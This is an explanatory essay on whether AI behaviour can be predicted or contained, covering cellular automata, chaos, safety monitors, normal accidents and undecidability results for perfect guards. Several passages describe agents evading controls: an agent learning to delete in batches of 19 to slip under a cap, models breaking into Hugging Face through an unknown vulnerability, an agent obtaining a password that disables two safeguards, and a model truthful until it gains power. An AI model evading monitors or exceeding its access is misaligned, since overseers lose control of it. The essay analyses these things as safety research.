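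Nielsen defines prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. By that standard, ruling out a future is a prediction, and physics rules out many. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so even a superintelligence very probably can't. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that after superintelligence any goal that humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable, but he conceded that Nielsen had good examples of goals that would not be.

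These exclusions are reliable but very loose. No law of physics stops an agent from emptying a mailbox or breaking into another company's servers.

Bostrom offered narrower predictions. If several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected that there might not be several. He also argued that the people who create a superintelligence can influence its values, and that a system with such power would make the world conform to them. Each plausible set of values would lead to its own end state, so anyone who knew the values would know roughly where the world was going. This would tell us far more than physics does, but it is much less certain. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake might give the system values nobody intended, and the robot that starts painting the floor red shows how easily training could lead to such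 a mistake.

He also objected to the opaque wall because, if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another. Vinge retreated to the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", although he still intuitively favoured the stronger version. Nielsen and Bostrom could accept the weaker claim without giving up any of their predictions.

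### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Wolfram suggested that many natural systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find their state after a million steps is to run all million or do an equally long computation. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that this matters only to someone who wants every detail. They tested the idea on Wolfram's 256 simplest cellular automata, each of which is a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row.

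Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the cell itself is white. Otherwise it becomes white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, nine black cells develop like this:

```
step 0   0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 1   0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0
step 2   1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1
step 3   0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0
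```

Now group the cells in threes, and call a group black only if all three of its cells are black. The nine black cells make three black groups at step 0, and only the middle group is still black at step 3. The groups follow a much simpler rule, number 128, by which a group stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. If *f* is one step of rule 146, *g* is one step of rule 128 and *P* is the grouping, then for every starting row *a*

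*P*(*f*(*f*(*f*(*a*)))) = *g*(*P*(*a*)).

Running the automaton for three steps and then grouping gives the same result as grouping first and then running the simple rule once.

This works because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row before. So no new long black runs form, and existing ones lose a cell from each end at every step. If the longest run in the first row has 30 cells, no row from step 14 onwards contains three adjacent black cells, and we know this holds for the millionth row without computing the rows in between.

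The simple rule leaves out everything smaller than a solid group. It counts seven of the eight possible groups as white, so it ignores nearly all of the random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld show in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that changing a few cells in the first row can alter an ever larger area of the later pattern without changing how any group is counted.

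They found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 automata, and didn't know whether the other 16 lack one or whether finding it would take more computing power. But nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 for which they knew of a proof, and one of its predictable coarse descriptions amounts to the trivial fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row. They had more success with a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can carry out any computation. Its coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure, though only by copying each cell unchanged from one step to the next.

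A coarse description that can be predicted may therefore not be an interesting one. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of description depends partly on us and partly on the system. The automaton determines which groupings follow a rule of their own, and we can choose only among those. Someone who needs to know about a different grouping may have to run every step.

### Whether learned systems have a coarse description

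For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to sort its possible situations into a few kinds, such as "working on the task", "blocked" and "getting around a restriction", and find a rule that predicts the next kind from the current one. The rule would have to work without information about the numbers inside the model. *Emergence* (2025) calls this property informational closure, and *Software in the natural world* (2024) compares systems that have it to software, which one can describe without describing the hardware.

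Some writers doubt that learned systems allow this. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the only way to predict a neural network's behaviour from its theory is, in effect, to run it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares language models to cellular automata whose behaviour can be found only by simulating them. But many automata turned out to have coarse descriptions, so the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds.

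The best case for optimism comes from research on training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging that describes aggregate quantities the way physics describes a gas. Researchers can already predict a model's final loss, a measure of its error on the training task, before an expensive training run. However, existing theory often can't predict when a network will stay reliable, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or which forms of reasoning will appear at a given size, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). Simon and colleagues prioritise accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case. They also expect that their mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, which include whether a model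 is lying.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a law of behaviour. They gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word, 20,000 times per model. They tested whether the moves between words satisfied "detailed balance", a condition from physics. For any three words A, B and C, it requires that multiplying the probabilities of the moves round the loop A→B→C→A gives the same result as multiplying those for the reverse loop, A→C→B→A. If the condition holds, each word can be given a score, and the scores of two words determine how much more likely a move between them is in one direction than in the other. For GPT-5 Nano, 140 sets of three words fitted the condition within the margin of error.

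A second agent, which proposed mathematical formulas to fit data, also matched it approximately. Song and colleagues then searched for an equation to calculate the score from the formula. Of the agent's 9,769 most probable moves, about 70 per cent went in the direction the equation favoured and 26 per cent went the other way. This regularity held across several models and prompts, but it is less exact than rule 128, which always predicts the groups in rule 146 correctly. The experiments also involved no agent that could do harm.

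Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a higher standard. They want a few internal variables that explain or predict what a model does without reference to its individual weights, just as pressure and density describe a fluid without reference to its individual molecules. One candidate is the internal picture of the board that a model seemed to form when trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, but a later study described this as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer et al. judge the evidence so far to be incomplete. Nobody seems to have found such a description for the behaviour that matters most to safety.

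### Weather and climate

A statistical forecast can succeed without any such internal variables, as weather statistics do. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days, however intelligent the forecaster. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) suggests that errors in a language model's long chains of reasoning may build up in a similar way, but offers this only as an illustration.

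Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The average temperature depends on things like the height of the sun, which day-to-day weather doesn't affect. Chaos in the weather changes which days are wet much more than it changes the number of wet days.

This works only while the statistics stay the same. They changed between Yue's two inboxes, and they also change when a company replaces the model behind its mailbox agent. AI Impacts adds that the system must not have several stable patterns it could settle into.

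The comparison also fails when the system adapts to whoever is predicting it, as a market may but a storm does not. If traders notice that a share rises every Friday, they buy it on Thursday and the pattern disappears. The mailbox agent could adapt in a similar way. Suppose the company finds that most wrong deletions come in batches of more than 20 and blocks such batches. If it then trains the agent to get more deletions through, the agent may learn to delete 19 at a time, and the company's original finding would no longer hold.

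We can sometimes predict outcomes despite this kind of adaptation. A chess engine responds to everything its opponent does, but we can still predict that it will win based on its ability rather than its habits. By the same reasoning, we would predict that a capable enough agent trying to get past a monitor will succeed, which is the outcome the monitor is meant to prevent.

Chaos also limits what AI systems can predict. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could carry out a plan in which a slight change in someone's tone of voice sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe, because nobody could predict the chain. But an agent that can keep adjusting its actions as events unfold needs much less foresight.

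### Which quantities have to be predictable

Yampolskiy himself writes that much future work on AI safety will be finding out what is predictable about intelligent machines. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the quantities that matter for safety are predictable, as the optimistic view requires. In the cellular automaton rule 146, for example, an observer can predict solid black groups a million steps ahead, but may have to run every step to find the colour of one particular cell.

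The number of messages an agent wrongly deletes in a typical month may be like the black groups. Whether it will ever send a password to a stranger may be more like the single cell, although a company could prevent that by keeping passwords out of the mailbox. Even a correct average can leave out the risk of a rare, large loss. Two agents might each lose ten messages a year on average, but one loses about ten every year, while the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 10,000 and otherwise loses none. After five years, the second agent would almost certainly have the better record.

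## The view that containing and attributing failures is enough

Some engineers and policy researchers argue that people don't need to predict every AI failure if they can limit the damage and hold someone responsible. For example, if a company can restore 10,000 lost messages in an afternoon, it hardly matters that nobody could predict when its AI agent would lose them. Proponents argue that people made other hazardous technologies tolerable in this way, without foreseeing every failure.

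Containing failures and attributing them are both old practices. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the nearly 4,000-year-old Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. Railways adopted signalling rules to keep two trains off the same track, and mines needed escape routes, which are useful even when no one knows which tunnel will collapse. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* makes a similar argument about electricity, which became safe enough for a child to use as people added layers of protection. But unlike electricity, an AI agent can work out how to remove the protections around it.

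### Containing the system around the AI

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object to the claim that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the models to find complex paths through a computer system, and they did. They argue that the failures were human, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and not properly isolated the test environment. They take containment to mean giving an agent credentials only for the systems it needs, dividing the network into segments, keeping permissions revocable, and recording enough activity to detect a runaway process. A hospital can do all this on its own computers without owning a frontier model or understanding how one works.

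Bloomfield and Rushby want strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the AI inside it. A guard checks the AI. If the guard also needs AI, for instance to recognise pedestrians, a simpler guard checks that one, and so on. The last guard is one that engineers built and verified by conventional methods. Engineers have long treated "software of uncertain pedigree" much the same way when they had to use it in critical systems.

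*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control but leaves collision avoidance to radar and a few simple rules. If the AI misjudges a gap, the simple system brakes and the passengers get a jerky ride. The AI's mistakes therefore make the car less reliable but not much more dangerous.

Their harder case is a plant with no separate safety system, where the existing control program is all that keeps it safe. Engineers can still put an AI in charge if a monitor returns control to the old program in time. They have to show three things:

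1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its permitted range, and switches before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can then keep the plant safe.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

Suppose a tank becomes unsafe at 100 degrees, and its heater can raise the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute. The monitor checks once a minute and switches to the old program at 90 degrees, and the old program needs 3 minutes to stop the rise. The temperature can reach 92 before the monitor reacts and 98 before it stops rising. This calculation holds whether the AI is competent, faulty or malicious, provided it can't tamper with the thermometer, the monitor or the heater. If the heater could add 5 degrees a minute, the temperature could reach 110, and the same monitor would not be enough, whichever AI was used. Winther and Fredriksen therefore consider the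 key question to be how fast the process can change. The AI can even keep learning while it runs, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) supplies the theory behind such designs, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under some set of worst-case conditions. Designers identify the hazards and then impose constraints in the software, the machinery or the organisation's rules to keep the system out of them. A reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The tank is safe even with an unreliable AI, while a mailbox agent that perfectly obeys the instruction "delete everything older than a year" may destroy records that the company is legally required to keep. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI developers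 routinely confuse the reliability of a component with the safety of the whole system, since a benchmark for "safety" or "alignment" tests only the model.

According to Dobbe, whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to observe the process, a model of how it behaves and the power to change it. Yue knew that her agent was deleting her email, but she had no power to stop it from her phone.

None of this helps against people who use AI to attack others, since they don't want to contain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can treat patients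 from paper records during a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launched it.

### Accountability in place of trust

The argument for attribution starts from the fact that we already hold people responsible without understanding their brains. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), Bryson pointed out that banks and governments have answered for their conduct for centuries, with auditors reading their accounts, although the people in them learn, act autonomously and have minds more inscrutable than any software. Bryson wants software firms to log who wrote which code, when and why, to test it before release and to monitor it afterwards. Firms would be liable for damage unless they could prove they had done this. This is weaker than strict liability, under which even a careful firm would have to pay.

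Bryson opposes making AI systems legally responsible for themselves. Legal deterrence relies on the suffering people feel when they lose money, status or liberty, and nobody knows how to build an AI that such losses would deter in the same way. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", useful to anyone who wanted to avoid their obligations. Her proposal is therefore more practical than Arvan's suggestion of policing AI as we police people, since a developer has assets to lose even if its model has none.

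However, Bryson also writes that we can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task and only that task. This is a demanding statistical forecast, so at least one prominent version of the view still involves prediction.

Attribution can also conflict with containment. Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety". If an engineer expects to lose her job for reporting that an agent got past a guard, she may keep quiet, and the guard will stay broken. Dobbe recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a "just culture", in which an organisation handles such reports separately from performance reviews and lets people appeal against its judgements. Such a culture can coexist with liability if the firm compensates the victim and the engineer keeps her job. But the firm may then have a financial reason to discourage her from writing anything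 down.

### Whether containment needs prediction after all

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defends resilience against an argument it attributes to the journalist Derek Thompson, that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. If Thompson is right, it's hard to see how anyone could know what to contain.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) suggest an answer in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink. Similarly, the cap on deletions works whether the mailbox agent is confused, badly trained or controlled by a hacker, so the company needs to know only what channels and powers the agent has.

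This is a good reply where the harm is familiar and only its cause is unknown, as with drowning, but it is weaker where the harm itself is new. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correcting errors before they cause failures requires well-defined safety requirements, since otherwise nobody can recognise an error. They also mention work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to two systems, one that monitored prescriptions and one that recognised faces for the criminal justice system. The method evidently works, but the hazards it found in both systems had gone unrecognised until then, even by the people who built and used the systems.

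General-purpose models make this harder. Their developers don't know where people will use them, so they can't anticipate specific hazards, as *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out. The company with the mailbox is in a better position, because it knows its agent handles mail and can list what the agent can do. Filing and deleting have few possible effects, but the single power to send messages lets the agent reveal a secret, agree to a contract or persuade an employee to hand over a password. To limit the harm from sending messages, the company has to predict how recipients will react.

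### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more general argument against relying on safeguards. He identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both, small failures will occasionally combine and spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from how the system is built, even if everyone tries hard to be safe.

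Safeguards can make this worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

The mailbox could fail in a similar way. Suppose the company adds a program that automatically restores any deleted invoice. The agent mistakes the restored invoice for new mail and deletes it again, and each deletion leaves another copy in the bin. When the bin is full, the mail server makes room by permanently erasing the oldest messages. Some messages that the agent deleted by mistake are then lost before anyone restores them, even though the restoring program and the bin both worked as their designers intended.

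Normal accident theory seems to fit AI well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact very quickly, and are built by competing developers who have other objectives besides safety. The paper's remedies include limiting AI systems' autonomy and speed, and how deeply society integrates them into important functions.

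But the theory is hard to test. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, presented the Fukushima disaster as the kind of catastrophe that normal accidents produce. A year later the plant's operator admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, wrote that Fukushima had not been a normal accident, because the operator "did not play safe". Investigators can usually find someone who could have been more careful. If every such discovery means a disaster no longer counts as a normal accident, few normal accidents will remain, and the theory will be of little use for judging how often safeguards fail in practice.

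Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run risky operations with very few accidents, including air traffic control, aircraft carriers, power grids and firefighting teams. *Organizing for Reliability* describes such groups as complex and under time pressure, yet "nearly error free" in the best cases. Their members worry constantly about failure and are reluctant to simplify. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar habits to people who study AI.

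Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organisations refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The high-reliability researchers themselves reported that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas companies running large language models do not understand their systems nearly that well.

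The good habits may not last either. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* explosion, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that an organisation can comply fully with its own safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding more safety devices. Engineers can often do better by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or separating its parts. Perrow himself favoured building systems from modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. For the mailbox, this suggests removing the agent's ability to delete before adding a second program to monitor it. Perrow's argument is strong against adding more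 and more safeguards, but much weaker against containment that simplifies the system.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Restoring a mailbox, learning from the mistake and compensating the customer all happen after the failure, and some failures would leave nobody able to do any of these. Perrow concluded that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist", and in 2012 he included existing nuclear power plants among the systems that should be abandoned.

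The view can handle some irreversible harm. The mailbox agent can't recall a confidential message it has sent, but the company can apologise, pay damages and change its procedures. Harm too large for anyone to repair or pay for is a problem for the view. If a firm is worth £10 billion, a court can take at most £10 billion from it, so liability gives the firm no more reason to avoid a loss of £2 trillion than one of £20 billion.

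Since recovery is no answer to such harm, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using resilience techniques to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. Groups can learn this way even when their first serious error would be their last. It works best when people know what kind of accident they narrowly avoided. Two aircraft that pass within 100 metres of each other have obviously had a near miss, because everyone knows what a collision is. It is much less obvious which AI incidents are early stages of a catastrophe and which are just expensive nuisances. A model like the one Arvan imagined, which tells the truth until it gains power over humanity, might give no warning.

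The remaining option is to withhold dangerous powers from the start, for example by never connecting an AI to the controls of a weapon. This is still containment, but it has to work the first time, and someone has to show in advance that it very probably will.

### Routes that nobody imagined

Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone could show this for an advanced system. People react far more slowly than software, and a system that knows someone is watching may behave differently. He also uses the psychologist J. J. Gibson's concept of an "affordance", an opportunity for action that depends on the observer's abilities. An adult can see that a doorknob is a way to leave a room, but a cat can't. A superintelligent system might similarly see ways out that no human could conceive of, a problem Yudkowsky calls cognitive uncontainability.

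Some of these objections don't apply to enforced limits. Yampolskiy defines monitoring as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they occur. A mail server can refuse the 51st deletion in an hour without predicting anything. It also works as fast as the agent, and it refuses the deletion however ingenious the agent's reasons are. Woodward and Rogoyski start from the premise that a system pursuing an objective will take whatever route exists, including ones its operator never considered, and conclude that operators must enforce limits instead of relying on instructions.

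But an operator can't close a route it doesn't know about. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound, citing attack campaigns that exploited unpatched systems and default passwords. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this claim badly, since they report that OpenAI's models got there partly by finding a previously unknown vulnerability. They also report Anthropic's statement that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If the mail server has such a flaw, an agent that finds it can get past the cap of 50 deletions.

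Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first, and they can watch for attempts to exploit them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. More capable models might be quieter. Taking a power away from an AI is more robust than policing its use, because there is less software in which to find a flaw. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't exploit a bug in the firewall.

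Yampolskiy adds that if no human takes part in a decision, it may become impossible in practice to trace the result to a human decision-maker. This is less of a problem for Bryson's proposal, which holds the manufacturer or operator responsible for the damage whether or not a person made the decision. The proposal would still require someone to find out whose system it was.

### The cost in usefulness

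An agent with no power to affect anything would be safe but useless. Every barrier limits what the AI can do, and sometimes that is its purpose. Winther and Fredriksen observe that a monitor which checks an AI's output will reject anything it doesn't recognise as acceptable, even when the output is smarter than a conventional program's, so the monitor limits how clever the system can be.

They prefer monitors that track the state of the plant and intervene only at the last moment, as with the tank. But late interventions can be rough. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly but may brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. They propose adding a second AI system between the main one and the brakes. For example, the main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The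 second system, which classifies the object only as possibly dangerous, would change lanes early, so that the emergency brakes never come on. This second system only has to reduce the number of emergency stops, not guarantee safety. However, it is also one more part that could interact with the others in unplanned ways.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that switching to a conventional safe program is possible only for a "rather small class" of systems. People often use AI because they can't describe the operating conditions in advance, and then they may not be able to write the simple monitor either. Winther and Fredriksen themselves say that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

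The time people must spend checking an AI's actions depends a great deal on whether those actions are reversible. If an employee had to approve each of the mailbox agent's 1,200 daily deletions, at five seconds each, the work would take 100 minutes a day. Looking through the bin once a week for important messages might take ten minutes. A company can therefore give an agent a lot of freedom where it can undo the results, and require approval only for actions it can't undo, such as sending a contract.

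Even a cheap barrier tends to weaken over time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences are likely to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates. If the cap on deletions causes a backlog every Monday, someone will eventually raise the cap. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in America's critical infrastructure is already happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing.

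### When the view would hold

A firm could let an AI agent pay its invoices. The bank would let the agent spend at most £10,000 a day, and every week an accountant would compare the payments with the firm's orders. The firm could lose at most £70,000 between checks. If it can afford that, it doesn't need to know which invoices the agent will get wrong.

This works only if the harm is actually limited. If the agent can also sign contracts, the firm could lose far more than £70,000 even if the agent stays within its daily allowance.

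The barriers must also be independent. Suppose the bank's limit and the accountant's check each fail in one week out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same week about once in 10,000 weeks. Now add a common-cause failure once in 1,000 weeks, such as the agent obtaining a password that disables both. Both will then fail together about once in 900 weeks, or 11 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is difficult to demonstrate how much diverse safeguards help in any particular case. It is harder still if the agent is looking for such a password.

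The firm must be able to recover from a wrong payment, either by discovering it while the bank can still recall it or by surviving the loss. It must also be able to trace each payment to the agent that made it and to someone accountable for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that dividing responsibility among developers, managers, operators and regulators can provide useful checks when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear. When they aren't, each may assume that another is watching.

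A firm could meet all these conditions and still be part of a much larger failure. If 10,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and an update makes all the agents pay false invoices in the same week, the total loss could reach £700 million. No single firm can limit that total, and an insurer that expected a few claims a week might be unable to pay.

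## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves open

If 10,000 firms run agents built on the same model, they would all benefit from a program that could check each update in advance and certify that it will do no harm. Theorems from the 1930s imply that no program can do this for all possible software. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from these theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

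### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable.

Suppose somebody has written a program called Halts that solves it. They could then use Halts to write another program:

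```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) returns "stops", loop for ever
    otherwise, stop
```

Contrary takes the text of a program *p*, uses Halts to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops for ever if Halts returns "stops", and stops if Halts returns "loops". Halts is wrong either way, so no correct version of it can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong about an author who looks up her own book and does the opposite of what it lists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about self-prediction needed a system inclined to defy forecasts, but Turing could write a program that does this.

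The halting-problem proof constructs a different program to defeat each proposed checker, so it doesn't show that any single program defeats them all. It may still be possible to prove whether a particular program stops. Undecidability therefore limits methods meant to work for all programs, whereas computational irreducibility, if a process has it, means there is no short cut to predicting that process's outcome.

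### From stopping to doing harm

Here is a small program with access to a mailbox:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes, add 2 to n
delete every message
```

The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and reaches the last line only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Determining whether this program is safe therefore requires settling the conjecture, which has nothing to do with email.

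The search for primes could be replaced by any computation *T* on any input *I*:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    do harm
```

Running *T* does no harm, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* stops. If a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will do harm, we could give it HaltHarm and learn whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

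Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as ever printing the letter X. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also does not cover questions with a time limit, because running a program for a million steps is enough to find out whether it deletes a message in that time.

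Harm is easier to confirm than safety. If a program will eventually do harm, running it for long enough will reveal this, but a program that has done no harm so far may still do some later. An algorithm can therefore list all the harmful programs by running every program for longer and longer, but no algorithm can list all the safe ones.

### A perfect filter

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the HaltHarm reduction to argue that "total containment" of a superintelligence is impossible. The research organisation that employed two of its authors announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

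The paper's definition of containment is much stricter than the headline suggests. A machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, which describes the state of the world. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that *R*(*D*) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room with no network connection would contain a system in the ordinary sense, but would not meet this definition because it would also prevent harmless actions. The theorem rules out a perfect filter. It does not affect the cap of 50 deletions an hour, which works without distinguishing good deletions from bad ones.

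The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objected that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system meets its specification.

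This is correct, but the problem can also arise within a single program. Suppose the mailbox agent runs any script that arrives as an attachment. Predicting what it will do with every possible email would then require predicting what every possible script will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if an agent's tools are general enough, no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the agent is unsafe on that input. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly assume that a superintelligence could run any program. The Centre answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That was easier to recommend in 2021 than it is now that agents routinely write and run their own code.

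Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because they think a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need a full programming language and the state of the world as input. Computability theory does not support this claim about what would be useful. They also concede that in the best case a checker would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. A checker that was wrong once in a trillion cases would be consistent with the theorem and reliable enough for most customers.

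Busy beavers show that a problem no algorithm can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the five-state case was still open, because nobody had proved that about 40 machines never stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Larger machines will require new methods, and no finite set of methods will be enough for all of them.

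### Guards that read the text

Companies usually filter a model's output before anyone uses it, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when such a filter can be perfect. They define the parts as follows:

- A generator takes a prompt and a random seed and always finishes with a string of text. It is "full" if every finite string is a possible output.
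- A policy is a set *B* of forbidden strings.
- A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, and either blocks the output or passes it.
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

A guard can be sound simply by blocking everything, or permissive simply by passing everything. The paper's first theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard, meaning one that is both sound and permissive, exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

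If an algorithm can tell whether a string belongs to *B*, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some string *w* belongs to *B*. We try prompts and seeds one after another until the generator produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. We then check whether the guard blocks *w*. This procedure works for every string, so it decides *B*. Therefore, no exact guard can exist if *B* is undecidable.

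Every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many strings. If it misclassified only 50, somebody could make it exact by adding a list of the 50 correct classifications, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. Every sound guard for such a policy therefore blocks infinitely many permitted strings. The same limits apply if the guard is another language model. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

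Whether a guard can enforce a company's policy exactly depends on how the policy is worded. A guard can exactly enforce a list of banned phrases but not a ban on false statements of arithmetic, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although it could if the statements involved only addition. A ban on scripts that would ever delete an invoice is also undecidable, by a version of Rice's theorem that Amer and colleagues prove for sequences of actions. They needed this version because the original theorem is about the results a program returns, and a program can do harm without returning any.

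Blocking too much can be unsafe. A guard that stops every email containing a password also stops an email warning a colleague that the password has leaked. The theorem only counts wrongly blocked strings, so we can't use it to judge whether any of them matter, but Amer and colleagues think safety assessments should include them.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related limit on systems that never make false claims. They call such a system safe, even if it sometimes replies "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it has general intelligence if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. No system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the system to check whether the program itself always stops, and loops forever if the reply is yes.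 A safe system can't reply yes, because that would make the reply false. The program therefore always stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system can't report it.

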